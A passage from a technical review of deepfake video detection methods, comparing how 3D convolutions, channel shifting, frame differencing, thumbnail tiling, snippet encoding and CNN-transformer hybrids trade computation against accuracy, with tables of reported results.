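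Depthwise convolution is more restrictive than splitting. A full layer has 65,536 3 × 3 × 3 patterns, one for each pair of input and output channels. The depthwise layer has 256, which all the outputs share. Suppose one channel responds to skin texture and another to blur. A single filter in the full layer can respond to texture in one frame followed by blur in the next. The depthwise layer can combine the two channels only after filtering each separately over time, so representing the same sequence may take several layers.

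The restriction doesn't seem to do obvious harm to accuracy. X3D is an action recognition network built largely from depthwise 3D filters. *3D differential decomposition for video deepfake detection with identity suppression* (Gao, Micheletto et al., 2026) compared it with I3D, which has four times as many parameters and needs more than five times as many operations. After training on all the forgery methods in FaceForensics++, X3D had an AUC of 89.5% on that dataset and I3D had 85.5%.

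In a separate test, Gao and colleagues trained both networks only on DeepFakes videos and evaluated them on other datasets. X3D did slightly better on WildDeepfake and DFDC but much worse on Celeb-DF, at 59.9% against 73.3%. It's unclear whether either network was pretrained, because Gao and colleagues list both as pretrained on action videos but also write that they trained all the competing models from scratch.

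Another way to reduce the number of weights is to simplify the input to the 3D layers. *A lightweight 3D convolutional neural network for deepfake detection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a channel transformation module to extract features with relatively few parameters, then combines those features across frames with 3D convolutions. Using fewer channels in the 3D layers removes many weights, because the number of weights grows with the product of input and output channels. Halving both in the 256-channel layer would cut it to 442,368 weights, even with full 3D filters.

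*STA-3D* notes that Liu, Zhu and colleagues also give the network spatial rich model features. Filters produce these by removing most of a picture's content and keeping its fine noise, which forging software may disturb. Video compression also disturbs this noise, so the features are probably most useful for high-quality files.

### Shifting channels between frames

It is possible to compare frames without any temporal weights at all. Lin, Gan and Han (2018), in *TSM*, start from a simple filter across three frames, where x is a value in the feature map and t the frame number:

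yₜ = w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ + w₃xₜ₊₁

To calculate y, the program lines up values from three frames, then multiplies them by the weights and adds the results. Lining up needs no arithmetic, and a 2D convolution already multiplies and adds across channels, so the temporal shift module only lines up the values. In the 256-channel layer, 32 channels take their values from the previous frame, 32 from the next frame, and the other 192 keep the current frame's values. An ordinary 2D convolution then mixes all 256 channels and so combines three frames, with no more weights or multiplications than before. Each further module extends the range by one frame in each direction.

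The limitation is that the filter receives each channel from only one frame. To measure how far an eyelid has moved, for example, the network has to represent the eyelid in two channels, one shifted and one unshifted.

Shifting channels adds no operations, but it still takes time because data has to move. When Lin and colleagues shifted every channel, latency on an ordinary processor rose by 13.7%, and accuracy fell 2.6 points below the plain 2D network because each frame had lost its own features. Shifting an eighth of the channels added only 3% to latency. They also moved the shift inside the residual branch, the part of a ResNet block that the shortcut bypasses, so that the shortcut still carried the unshifted features. There, accuracy was highest when a quarter of the channels were shifted.

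Lin and colleagues tested the module on action recognition, where the benefit depended heavily on the dataset. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 74.1% on Kinetics, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action, and from 20.5% to 47.3% on Something-Something V1, which depends much more on the order of events. Most face swaps have faults within single frames as well as between them, so a deepfake detector would probably gain less than the module gained on Something-Something V1.

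Another version handles live video, where future frames aren't available. It stores an eighth of the channels from each frame and inserts them into the next. For ResNet-50 the stored features take 0.9 megabytes, and the network can classify every frame as it arrives instead of waiting for a clip. Lin and colleagues measured a latency of 35 milliseconds on a Galaxy Note8 phone. A 3D network can't easily process frames as they arrive because its filters also use the next frame.

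### STIL: computing the differences explicitly

A network with shifted channels still has to learn that changes between frames matter. *Spatiotemporal Inconsistency Learning for DeepFake Video Detection* (Gu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) builds subtraction between frames into the network. Its STIL block replaces the 3 × 3 convolution in every block of a ResNet-50. The STIL block first splits the channels equally between a spatial path and a temporal path, so a layer with 256 channels sends 128 down each.

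The spatial path works on one frame at a time. It shrinks the feature maps to half their height and width, applies two narrow filters (1 × 3 and 3 × 1) and enlarges the result again. This lets it cover a wider area with little computation. It then adds the original maps back and converts the result to weights between 0 and 1, which highlight regions that look suspicious. Finally, it applies a 3 × 3 convolution to the original maps, multiplies the resulting features by the weights, and applies another 3 × 3 convolution.

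The temporal path begins by reducing its 128 channels to eight. It then cuts each frame into vertical slices one position wide and compares every slice with the same slice in the next frame:

sₜ = Conv(xₜ₊₁) − xₜ

Here xₜ is a slice in frame t, and Conv is a learned filter that covers three neighbouring positions along the slice. The last frame has no next frame, so its difference is set to zero. A parallel branch does the same with horizontal slices.

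The filter allows for ordinary movement. Suppose a slice contains the values 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 and the bright spot moves down one position in the next frame, giving 0, 0, 0, 9, 0. Plain subtraction would give −9 in one place and 9 in the next. A filter that has learned to shift the second frame's values up one position would cancel the movement and leave zeros. If the spot jumped three positions, the difference would remain.

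Each set of differences passes through a few small filters and becomes another map of weights between 0 and 1. The block averages the vertical and horizontal maps and multiplies the temporal path's 128 channels by the result. The differences therefore determine which parts of the existing features are emphasised for later layers, but do not become features themselves.

In the last step, the block adds information from the spatial path to the temporal one. It averages each spatial channel over the whole picture and uses the result to set how much of that channel to add to the temporal features. It then applies a 3 × 3 convolution to the sum and joins the two halves. Gu and colleagues also tried sending information the other way, or in both directions, but accuracy was lower for most forging methods.

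The paper gives no parameter or operation counts. If the main convolutions are all ordinary, its formulas imply about 541,000 weights for a 256-channel block, slightly fewer than the 2D convolution the block replaces. The paper reports accuracies, in percent, for training and testing on the same dataset. The FaceForensics++ columns are averages over that dataset's four forging methods.

| Detector | FaceForensics++ HQ | FaceForensics++ LQ | Celeb-DF | DFDC preview | WildDeepfake |
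|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 90.7 | 86.8 | – | – | – |
| I3D | 93.1 | 86.9 | 99.2 | 80.8 | 62.7 |
| Xception, frame scores averaged | 98.1 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| STIL | 98.6 | 94.8 | 99.8 | 89.8 | 84.1 |

The 3D networks did worse than averaging Xception's scores for single frames. On WildDeepfake, I3D was more than 20 points behind. The test wasn't fair to 3D networks, so this is limited evidence against the idea that comparing frames is what makes a detector accurate. Gu and colleagues spread the frames evenly over each video, using eight for training and 16 for testing. In a ten-second video, eight frames are more than a second apart, too far to show flicker. I3D also shrinks the time dimension eightfold, which leaves its last layers a single time step during training. In other set-ups, de Lima and colleagues and Rashidi and colleagues both found R3D ahead of Xception, though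 neither result is strong.

The same sampling affects STIL. Its "adjacent" frames were really far apart, so whatever the differences captured, it was not flicker between consecutive frames.

STIL's lead over Xception is tiny on HQ video. The published scores fit a test of 280 videos for each forging method, 140 real and 140 fake, so each video accounts for 0.36 points. Across all four methods, STIL got five more of the 1,120 classifications right. On LQ video it got 27 more right, 13 of them on NeuralTextures, which mainly changes the mouth. STIL's five-point gain on the DFDC preview set is also too large to be a rounding difference.

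Gu and colleagues tested the block on low-quality (LQ) video with parts removed. The spatial path alone averaged 88.8% and the temporal path alone 85.7%, while the two together reached 93.8%. Passing information from one path to the other added another point. The separate vertical and horizontal slices, the most distinctive part of the design, helped only on NeuralTextures, where they scored 91.8%, compared with 87.5% for differences taken over whole feature maps. The two approaches scored the same on DeepFakes, Face2Face and FaceSwap.

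When trained on FaceForensics++ LQ and tested on Celeb-DF, STIL reached an AUC of 75.58%, compared with 65.5% for Xception. This gain is larger than most of the gains within a single dataset. Gu and colleagues attribute it to the temporal evidence, and Zheng and colleagues give the same explanation for FTCN.

### Using differences as the input

If the evidence of a deepfake lies in the differences between frames, a detector could take those differences as input and need no special layers. *VoD* (Xu, Pedersen and Raja, 2025) subtracts consecutive frames and passes the results to X3D. It reports good results on FaceForensics++ and uneven ones on datasets not used in training.

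Gao and colleagues go further. They use no 3D filters, and they repeat the subtraction up to six times, taking differences of differences. Suppose the brightness at one position is 10, 12, 14 and 16 in four frames. The first differences are 2, 2 and 2, and the second differences are 0 and 0, so steady change disappears. If the third value is 19 instead, the first differences are 2, 7 and −3, and the second differences are 5 and −10. Repeated subtraction makes irregularities stand out, but it also amplifies camera noise.

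The method takes differences along time, height or width, then stacks the resulting slices into one tall image for an ordinary 2D ResNet-18. Thumbnail methods similarly tile several frames into one image, but this method keeps every slice at full size. Gao and colleagues hoped that subtraction would also remove a person's identity, which detectors tend to memorise. In their pictures, one subtraction over time removes most of the recognisable face.

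Subtraction helps on some datasets but not on others. Compared with stacked raw frames, differences over time raised the AUC from 91.6% to as much as 96.9% on FaceForensics++ and from 91.3% to 94.9% on DFDC. On Celeb-DF and WildDeepfake, raw frames did better than any number of subtractions. Differences helped most when the test videos were darker than the training videos, raising the score from 82.4% to 95.4%. Much of that gain probably comes from subtraction cancelling any brightness that two frames share.

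The single-difference network has 11.18 million parameters and needs 29.18 billion operations. The paper's text also gives 13.6 billion, but the higher figure seems more plausible because it matches what ResNet-18 would need for 16 separate frames, and stacking them doesn't reduce the number of pixels. Larger versions run a separate ResNet-18 for each direction and each number of subtractions, up to 18 in all, and combine their outputs.

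Gao and colleagues tested several of these designs under one protocol. The networks in the FaceForensics++ column trained on all its forging methods, and those in the last column trained only on DeepFakes:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | AUC, FaceForensics++ | Average AUC, three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3D | 3.0 | 5.1 | 89.5 | 59.0 |
| One difference, one ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 29.2 | 96.9 | 51.4 |
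| I3D | 12.3 | 27.9 | 85.5 | 62.2 |
| STIL | 22.7 | 76.1 | 97.0 | 60.7 |
| All differences, 18 ResNet-18s | 201.2 | 525.2 | 98.2 | 61.0 |

STIL uses almost three times as many operations as I3D here, despite having no 3D filters. Comparing frames adds little computation, but STIL runs a 50-layer image network on all 16 frames, at about 4 billion operations per frame. I3D has a lighter backbone and reduces the number of time steps as it goes deeper. A lightweight temporal module saves computation only relative to a 3D version of the same backbone.

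The I3D figure also differs by a factor of almost exactly eight from the 222.7 billion that Xu and colleagues list in their thumbnail paper. Using a 64-frame clip and counting multiplications and additions separately would account for the difference.

In the last column, the single-difference network does little better than guessing, and on Celeb-DF it does worse, scoring 44.8%. Training on one forging method makes this a hard test for every network in the table, but the result is still evidence against the idea that removing identity alone helps a detector recognise new fakes. Combining 18 networks raises the average to 61.0%, slightly below I3D, which has a sixteenth of the parameters.

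## Grouping several frames into one input

Running the backbone on every frame takes the most computation, and lightweight ways of comparing frames don't reduce it. Grouping frames can, but researchers use the term for two techniques. Tiling puts several frames side by side in one image, which an ordinary image network processes in a single pass. Snippet methods divide the video into short runs of frames, encode each frame separately, and compare the results within and between runs. Only tiling reduces the computation per frame, and only if the tiles are smaller than the original frames.

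### Tiling frames into one picture

*Can An Image Classifier Suffice For Action Recognition?* (Fan, Chen and Panda, 2021) applies tiling to action recognition. Its method, SIFAR, arranges eight frames in a 3 × 3 grid with one space blank and trains an image transformer on the result. With 224 × 224 pixel frames, SIFAR reached 80.2% accuracy on Kinetics, compared with 74.1% for the temporal shift module, although SIFAR's backbone was also much larger. SIFAR has no temporal layers, but it keeps the tiles at full size, so computation still grows in proportion to the number of frames.

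TALL (short for "thumbnail layout"), which Xu and colleagues published in 2023, takes four consecutive frames of 224 × 224 pixels, shrinks each to 112 × 112, and places them in reading order in a 2 × 2 grid. The resulting thumbnail is the same size as one original frame, so an ordinary image network can classify it. During training, TALL also blacks out a square at the same place in all four frames. Forging software usually alters each frame separately, and Xu and colleagues reason that hiding the same region in every frame forces the network to rely on inconsistencies between the parts that remain visible.

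The best version of TALL, TALL-Swin, uses Swin-B, a transformer that saves computation by limiting self-attention to square windows. In alternate blocks, the windows shift by half their width so information can pass between them. A window that crosses a boundary between frames in the thumbnail contains patches from two or more frames, and self-attention compares those patches as if they were neighbouring parts of one picture.

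How often the network mixes frames depends on the size of its attention windows. Swin-B starts with a grid of 56 × 56 patches and merges them in stages to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. In the third stage, which has 18 of the network's 24 blocks, each frame of the thumbnail covers 7 × 7 positions. With the standard 7 × 7 windows, each unshifted window covers exactly one frame, so only the shifted windows mix frames. Xu and colleagues enlarged the windows to 14 × 14 in the first three stages, so one third-stage window covers all four frames.

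### What tiling saves

Xu and colleagues use four formulas to compare how much computation self-attention takes in different networks. In the formulas, T is the number of frames, N the number of patches in a full-size picture, P the number of patches in a window and C the number of channels. The last column below gives the computation in one layer for four frames, with N = 196, P = 49 and C = 512, the sizes in Swin-B's third stage with standard windows.

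| Network | Formula | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, each frame separately | 4TNC² + 2TN²C | 979 million |
| Swin, each frame separately | 4TNC² + 2TPNC | 861 million |
| ViViT, all frames together | 4TNC² + 2T²N²C | 1,451 million |
| TALL-Swin, one thumbnail | TNC² + ½TPNC | 215 million |

The first term in each formula covers the multiplications that transform every patch's channels, and the second covers the comparisons between patches. The ViViT formula above corrects the published version, which has 4TNC as its first term, without the square. The published version would give a total of 631 million, less than ViT needs to process the same frames separately. This can't be right, because processing the frames together requires the same transformations and more comparisons.

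TALL-Swin's formula is exactly a quarter of Swin's. T frames make T/4 thumbnails, and each thumbnail costs as much as one full-size frame:

T/4 × (4NC² + 2PNC) = TNC² + ½TPNC

The reduction in computation comes entirely from discarding three quarters of the pixels. Processing four separate frames of 112 × 112 pixels would take the same amount of computation as processing the thumbnail, and so would processing only one of every four full-size frames. The benefit of tiling is that it lets the model compare the frames without extra layers. The larger windows require slightly more computation. Fan and colleagues list 138 billion operations for SIFAR with standard windows and 147 billion with windows twice as wide.

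Losing resolution does surprisingly little harm. Xu and colleagues trained versions of TALL-Swin on FaceForensics++ HQ, without the masks, and measured their AUC on two other datasets:

| Layout | Size of each tile | Operations (billions) | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 224 × 224 | 47.5 | 83.13 | 73.01 |
| 2 × 2 | 112 × 112 | 47.5 | 87.60 | 74.32 |
| 3 × 3 | about 75 × 75 | 47.5 | 83.18 | 72.98 |
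| 4 × 4 | 56 × 56 | 47.5 | 80.18 | 70.45 |
| 2 × 2 | 224 × 224 | 185 | 88.15 | 75.01 |
| 3 × 3 | 224 × 224 | 253 | 88.69 | 75.98 |

Keeping the four frames at full size takes 3.9 times as much computation and adds only 0.55 points on Celeb-DF and 0.69 on DFDC. But shrinking the tiles further to fit nine frames in the same thumbnail removes the gain over single frames, and with 16 the network does worse than on single frames. Cropping a 112 × 112 piece from each frame instead of shrinking it lowered the Celeb-DF score to 78.55%, which suggests that keeping the whole face in view matters more than fine detail.

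The ratios in this table are more reliable than the absolute figures. Nine full-size tiles have nine times the pixels of one frame and should need about 430 billion operations, but the table lists 253 billion. The 47.5 billion operations listed for one picture are also about three times what Fan and colleagues' counts imply for the same backbone and picture size.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

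TALL-Swin's best-known result, an AUC of 90.79% on Celeb-DF, is 7.66 points above Swin-B's score on single frames. Tiling is only one of three changes behind that gain:

| Version | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 83.13 | 73.01 |
| Thumbnail with standard windows | 85.60 | 73.32 |
| Thumbnail with larger windows | 87.60 | 74.32 |
| Thumbnail with larger windows and masks | 90.79 | 76.78 |

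The thumbnail alone accounts for about a third of the gain on Celeb-DF and less than a tenth on DFDC, where the masks contribute the most. Xu and colleagues don't report how larger windows or masks affect a network that scores single frames, so part of the improvement may not come from grouping. Masking a different place in each frame gave 89.33% on Celeb-DF, about 1.5 points lower than masking the same place in all four.

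The arrangement of the tiles also matters. Without masks, the 2 × 2 grid in reading order scored 87.60% on Celeb-DF, while three other arrangements scored between 84.93% and 86.66%. Fan and colleagues found a much larger effect on Something-Something V2, where the order of events matters. Accuracy was 60.8% with a 3 × 3 grid and 44.4% with all the frames in one row. They attribute this to the square layout, which minimizes the greatest distance between any two frames.

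The 90.79% is probably a little optimistic, because Xu and colleagues compared all these settings on Celeb-DF and DFDC, the same datasets they used for their main cross-dataset results.

### How much the order of the frames matters

If TALL teaches an image network about time, then changing the order of the tiles should hurt. Xu and colleagues tried this with three backbones (AUC, with the Swin-B versions again trained without masks):

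| Order of tiles | Swin-B, Celeb-DF | Swin-B, DFDC | ResNet-50, Celeb-DF | ResNet-50, DFDC | EfficientNet-B4, Celeb-DF | EfficientNet-B4, DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thumbnail | 83.13 | 73.01 | 76.38 | 64.01 | 78.19 | 66.81 |
| Random | 85.85 | 70.30 | 78.14 | 64.12 | 81.01 | 66.13 |
| Reverse | 86.65 | 72.37 | 78.54 | 64.87 | 81.66 | 66.69 |
| Forward | 87.60 | 74.32 | 80.90 | 65.54 | 83.37 | 67.15 |

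Forward order is best in every column, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the networks learn temporal dependencies. But on Celeb-DF, much of the gain over single frames remains when the tiles are in random order. Swin-B keeps about 60% of its gain, EfficientNet-B4 a little over half, and ResNet-50 about 40%.

The networks could still be using time, because shuffling removes information about the direction and sequence of movement but leaves evidence of flicker. If a pasted face sits two pixels too far to the left in one frame out of four, the mismatch is there in any order. Flicker also looks much the same when the frames are reversed. The gain that remains after shuffling could therefore come from comparing frames, or from something simpler, such as having four views of the face in each input or less fine texture to memorise. A thumbnail made of four copies of one frame would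 help to separate these explanations, but none of the published tests includes one.

The DFDC results are harder to explain. Swin-B scored 70.30% with shuffled tiles, almost three points below its single-frame score, although the thumbnail still contained four frames to compare. Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether they retrained the network on shuffled thumbnails. If they shuffled the tiles only for the test, the score may be lower partly because the network hadn't been trained on such images. Leaving the last tile blank similarly lowered the DFDC score, to 69.51%.

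Fan and colleagues ran a clearer version of the experiment on action recognition, training SIFAR on frames in the normal order and changing the order only for the test. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 79.7% on Kinetics and from 60.8% to 39.4% on Something-Something V2. Reversing them lowered accuracy on Something-Something V2 to 23.9%, presumably because many actions in reverse look like a different action in the dataset. An image network can therefore learn the order of tiles when the labels depend on it. Whether a face is fake seldom depends on which way the video runs, so learning the order helps a deepfake detector less.

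There is also evidence that some of TALL's advantage does not come from modeling time. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Inconsistency via Thumbnail Layout for Face Deepfake Detection*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2024) took detectors trained on FaceForensics++ and tested them on still pictures of bedrooms, some real and some generated. TALL's average AUC was 68.3%, compared with 54.7% for the best of three frame-based detectors. This gap more likely comes from differences in backbones and pretraining than from anything the network learned by comparing frames.

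### Compressed and distorted video

TALL-Swin's clearest weakness is heavily compressed video. On FaceForensics++ LQ its accuracy is 92.82%, compared with 96.15% for ISTVT, a video transformer that needs nearly ten times as many operations. The gap is much smaller on HQ video, where TALL-Swin reaches 98.65% and ISTVT 99.00%. Xu and colleagues suggest that shrinking the frames removes too much of the detail that remains after compression.

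TALL++, the extended version that Xu, Liang and colleagues presented in 2024, casts doubt on that explanation. It keeps the 112 × 112 tiles and still reaches 96.32% on LQ video, so most of the missing accuracy must have been recoverable from the small frames. TALL++ makes three changes:

- It adds a learned set of numbers to each patch to identify its frame. Without this, the network has no direct indication that two patches on either side of a seam come from different frames.
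- A graph reasoning block treats the 49 positions in the last feature map as points in a network. It learns how strongly each point should influence the others, then adds the combined result to the original features.
- During training, a penalty discourages differences between the high-level features of adjacent frames.

The penalty favors features that stay steady from frame to frame, on the reasoning that compression disturbs individual pixels more than high-level content, so steady features should survive it better. It applies to fakes as well as real videos, which may seem odd because a detector is supposed to find differences between frames.

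The improvement is modest outside compressed video, with AUC rising from 90.79% to 91.96% on Celeb-DF and from 76.78% to 78.51% on DFDC. The graph block accounts for slightly more than half of each increase. Tile order also seems to matter more in TALL++, which loses 3.6 points on Celeb-DF when the tiles are shuffled, about twice as many as TALL without masks.

Xu and colleagues list TALL++ at 67.5 billion operations and 88 million parameters, up from 47.5 billion and 86 million. The source of the extra 20 billion operations is unclear, since applying the two million added parameters at 49 positions would need only about 0.1 billion multiply-adds.

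The TALL++ paper's comparison of detectors trained and tested on the same dataset is unreliable. It lists AUCs of 91.12% for TALL++ and 84.12% for STIL on WildDeepfake, but the figures for STIL and Xception match the accuracies in the earlier STIL paper, so the table probably mixes AUC with accuracy.

Both versions of TALL cope well with distortions that were absent from training. The tests cover seven kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. These are AUCs averaged over the levels:

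| Detector | Noise | Blur | Compression | All seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 53.8 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 78.3 |
| FTCN | 53.1 | 95.8 | 86.4 | 89.5 |
| TALL-Swin | 85.3 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.1 |
| TALL++ | 88.7 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.0 |

The compression score covers mild as well as severe compression, so it can be high despite the weak result on LQ video. The masks contribute little, since TALL-Swin averages 96.7% without them. Shrinking the frames may help here if it averages neighbouring pixels, because averaging reduces noise.

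Every detector in the table scored at least 99.4% on the undistorted videos, so the distortion test shows how distortion affects detection of fakes that were easy to begin with. The original TALL paper describes adding the distortions to fake videos but doesn't mention the real ones. If the real videos stayed clean, a detector could raise its score just by recognising distortion.

### Replacing attention in the thumbnail

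*Dual-PST* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the 2 × 2 thumbnail but replaced Swin with a state-space model, which processes the patches one after another and updates a running summary of fixed size. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of patches, rather than with the square of that number as in full self-attention. Dual-PST scans the thumbnail four times, starting from a different corner each time, to avoid favouring one direction.

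A second branch processes the four frames separately. It then leaves out each frame in turn and joins the features of the other three in chronological order. The network combines the four resulting sets of features with those from the thumbnail.

On FaceForensics++ LQ, Dual-PST has a higher AUC than TALL-Swin (96.38% against 94.57%) but slightly lower accuracy (92.29% against 92.82%). It does worse than TALL-Swin on unfamiliar fakes, scoring 84.28% on Celeb-DF after training on HQ video, more than six points lower. Dual-PST's backbone was pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1K, which may explain part of the gap.

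The second branch, which joins three frames, helps more than the state-space model does. With a Swin Transformer processing the thumbnail, the Celeb-DF score was 81.60%. Adding the second branch raised it to 84.02%, and then replacing Swin with the state-space model added another 0.26 points.

Liu and colleagues describe the computational load as low but give no parameter counts, operation counts or timings. Swin's computation already grows only in proportion to picture size because of its windows, so a state-space model can save less relative to Swin than relative to full self-attention. If the second branch takes the frames at full size, as the description implies, Dual-PST processes five pictures where TALL processes one.

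### Encoding small groups separately

Snippet methods keep every frame at full size. In *Delving into the Local* (2022), Gu, Chen and colleagues tried to fix a weakness in STIL, whose evenly spaced frames were too far apart to show subtle movement. They took snippets of four consecutive frames from different parts of the video, using four snippets for training and eight for testing. This covers both frame-to-frame changes and a longer stretch of the video.

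The detector adds two kinds of module to a ResNet-50, alternating them from block to block. The module that compares frames within a snippet works much like STIL's temporal path, but it subtracts neighbouring frames in both directions. It then combines neighbouring frames with a short filter whose weights it recalculates for each snippet.

The module that compares snippets first averages each channel over the whole picture, leaving one number per channel and frame. On a 14 × 14 feature map, this cuts the data to compare by a factor of 196. The module then uses small filters and differences across snippets to decide which channels to strengthen.

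Both modules raised accuracy on FaceForensics++ LQ. Averaged over the four forgery methods, the plain ResNet-50 scored 91.6%, compared with 94.6% with only the within-snippet module, 93.9% with only the between-snippet module and 96.8% with both. STIL averaged 94.8%, but it used 16 frames per test video instead of 32, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new sampling contributed. When trained on LQ video and tested on unfamiliar fakes from Celeb-DF, the snippet detector reached an AUC of 77.65%, about two points above STIL.

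Gu and colleagues don't report how much computation their snippet detector needs, but we can roughly compare it with TALL because both use eight groups of four frames per test video. The snippet detector's ResNet-50 uses about 4 billion multiply-adds per image, or about 128 billion for all 32 frames, not counting the added modules. TALL with the same backbone processes each group as a single thumbnail, so it needs about 32 billion for the eight thumbnails.

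The group can be as small as two frames. *Dynamic Inconsistency-aware DeepFake Video Detection* (2021) presents DIANet, which extracts features from a pair of frames and compares them locally and over the whole face. Gu and colleagues list its AUC on Celeb-DF as 70.40%, seven points below their own detector's.

Snippets also raise a problem with labels. A video labelled fake may contain unaltered stretches, so some of its snippets are real. Gu, Yao and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Contrastive Inconsistency Learning for Deepfake Video Detection*, address this during training. Their method draws the features of real snippets together and pushes those from fake videos away, with a force that depends on how similar the two snippets already are:

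weight = ((1 − s) / 2)²

The similarity s runs from −1 to 1. A snippet from a fake video that closely resembles a real one, with s = 0.9, gets a weight of 0.0025 and has almost no effect, while one with s = −0.5 gets a weight of 0.56. The small layers that calculate these similarities are needed only during training, so they add no computation when the detector runs.

*Swin-Fake* (Gong, Li and Chong, 2024) uses the group only during training. It passes full-size frames from across a video separately through Swin-Tiny, which has about a third of Swin-B's parameters. It alters each frame at random, for example by cropping it or erasing a patch. Training penalises differences between the features of every pair of frames from the same video, or 28 pairs for eight frames. Like the penalty in TALL++, this applies to both real and fake videos. The aim is for an obvious fake frame to help the network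 classify less obvious frames from the same video.

This group training raised accuracy on FaceForensics++ from 89.4% to 94.3% and on DFDC from 91.4% to 93.7%. It adds no computation when the detector runs, and it doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

Swin-Fake nevertheless reached an AUC of 88.8% on Celeb-DF, slightly higher than TALL-Swin without masks, but only 71.8% on DFDC. If the Celeb-DF score is sound, a detector can do about as well as TALL on that dataset without comparing frames when it runs. However, Gong and colleagues added 2,000 real videos from DFDC to the FaceForensics++ training set, an advantage TALL-Swin did not have.

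## Combining convolutional networks with transformers

TALL reduces the computation attention needs by shrinking the frames. Hybrid detectors instead run a convolutional network first, so the transformer receives a short summary of each frame rather than every patch. The transformer can then compare frames that are far apart, which a filter that spans three frames can't do directly. Whether this saves computation depends on the convolutional network. Some hybrids add a transformer to a 3D network that already needs a lot of computation, which increases the total.

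### How the cost of attention grows with the number of frames

In a clip of T frames with N patches each, joint attention compares every patch with all TN patches, including itself, which takes (TN)² comparisons. Separate attention, also called factorised attention, has two steps. The spatial step compares the patches within each frame, which takes TN² comparisons, and the temporal step compares the patches at the same position in different frames, which takes NT².

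For 16 frames of 196 patches, joint attention makes (16 × 196)² = 9,834,496 comparisons, while separate attention makes 16 × 196² + 196 × 16² = 664,832. If a convolutional network has already reduced each frame to a single vector (a list of numbers), attention needs only 16² = 256 comparisons.

With separate spatial and temporal attention, the network cannot directly compare different positions in different frames. If a face moves sideways by more than the width of a patch, the temporal step compares one part of the face with another. The network then needs several layers to match the same part across frames.

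Comparisons are only part of the work, because each layer also transforms the channels of every token. These are the totals for one layer with 768 channels, a common width:

| Method | Comparisons | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Joint attention | 9,834,496 | 37.3 billion |
| Separate attention | 664,832 | 30.6 billion |
| One vector per frame | 256 | 0.11 billion |

Separate attention makes about a fifteenth as many comparisons as joint attention but reduces the arithmetic by only 18%, partly because the temporal step needs its own transformations. It reduces memory use much more. Transformers usually make several sets of comparisons, called heads, in parallel. With 12 heads, the comparison results take up about 470 megabytes per layer in joint attention and about 32 in separate attention, unless the software avoids storing them all at once.

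Reducing each frame to one vector saves far more computation, but the convolutional network adds some of its own. For 16 frames, EfficientNet-B0 needs about 6 billion multiply-adds and ResNet-50 about 65 billion, compared with about 370 billion for twelve layers of separate attention.

### A 2D network on each frame

*CAST* (Thakre, Nagwekar and colleagues, 2025) uses the least compute-intensive of these arrangements. Its detector takes 16 evenly spaced frames and runs EfficientNet-B0 on each, producing a grid of positions (7 × 7 in the standard network) with 1,280 channels. It averages over the grid to get one vector per frame, then adds learned numbers that mark the order of the frames. A transformer then compares the 16 vectors.

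Averaging removes the information about where in the face each feature was. CAST restores some of it with cross-attention, which compares one set of tokens with another, in this case the 16 frame vectors with the 49 grid positions, for a total of 784 comparisons. For each frame vector, the network weights the positions' features by their relevance, combines them and adds the result to the vector. It then averages the 16 vectors and classifies the video.

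CAST averages the features for each of the 49 positions over all 16 frames, so a fault that appears in only one frame contributes a sixteenth of the value. In a ten-second video, those 16 frames are more than half a second apart. CAST therefore can't measure flicker between consecutive frames of the video.

Thakre and colleagues trained several versions on FaceForensics++ HQ. They tested them on Celeb-DF, DFDC and DeepfakeDetection (DFD), a Google collection of more than 3,000 videos. These are the AUCs:

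| Version | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without cross-attention | 98.12 | 66.18 | 90.10 | 69.26 |
| Self-attention on each stream, then joined | 96.38 | 71.41 | 87.24 | 66.75 |
| Cross-attention in the reverse direction | 97.93 | 71.25 | 90.41 | 71.50 |
| Cross-attention without the projection layers | 98.60 | 68.14 | 88.49 | 74.19 |
| Full CAST | 98.98 | 76.98 | 93.31 | 81.25 |

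Cross-attention appears to add about 11 points on Celeb-DF and 12 on DFDC. But removing the projection layers, which only recombine the 1,280 channels, lowers performance by almost nine points on Celeb-DF and seven on DFDC. Because such a small change has such a large effect, some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs. All the versions also keep a transformer, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparing the frames works better than averaging their scores.

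A transformer that processes only 16 tokens is fast but can still be large. A standard layer with 1,280 channels has about 20 million parameters, roughly four times as many as EfficientNet-B0, but needs only about 0.3 billion multiply-adds for 16 tokens. The term "lightweight", which Thakre and colleagues use for the B0 version, therefore fits its backbone better than the whole detector. Replacing B0 with the much larger EfficientNet-B5 raised the AUC on FaceForensics++ to 99.49% but lowered it on all three unfamiliar datasets.

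### Temporal and 3D convolutions before the transformer

The full FTCN model adds a transformer to the temporal convolutions. The convolutions turn a 32-frame clip into 16 time steps, and each step is averaged across the image to give one vector. A single transformer layer compares these vectors with one another and with a classification token, an extra token that collects the information used to classify the clip. Zheng and colleagues added this layer to catch slow changes, such as a gradually fading mole or wrinkle, that short filters may miss.

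The full detector has 26.6 million parameters. Its layer sizes imply that about 16 million are in the convolutions and 10 million in the transformer and the projection before it. They also imply that the convolutions need roughly 60 to 70 billion multiply-adds per clip and the transformer only about 0.2 billion. The hybrid needs less computation than an ordinary 3D ResNet-50, but the saving comes from its narrower filters.

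The transformer also contributes less to accuracy than the convolutions. With training on Face2Face alone, adding one transformer layer raised the average AUC from 97.5% to 98.9%, while two layers gave 98.5% and three gave 98.2%. An ordinary 3D ResNet-50 with all its temporal filtering removed scored only 77.7%.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues scrambled the pixels in the same way in every frame. This destroyed the image of the face but kept each pixel's changes over time. The convolutional part still scored 95.8%, which is strong evidence that it relies on those changes.

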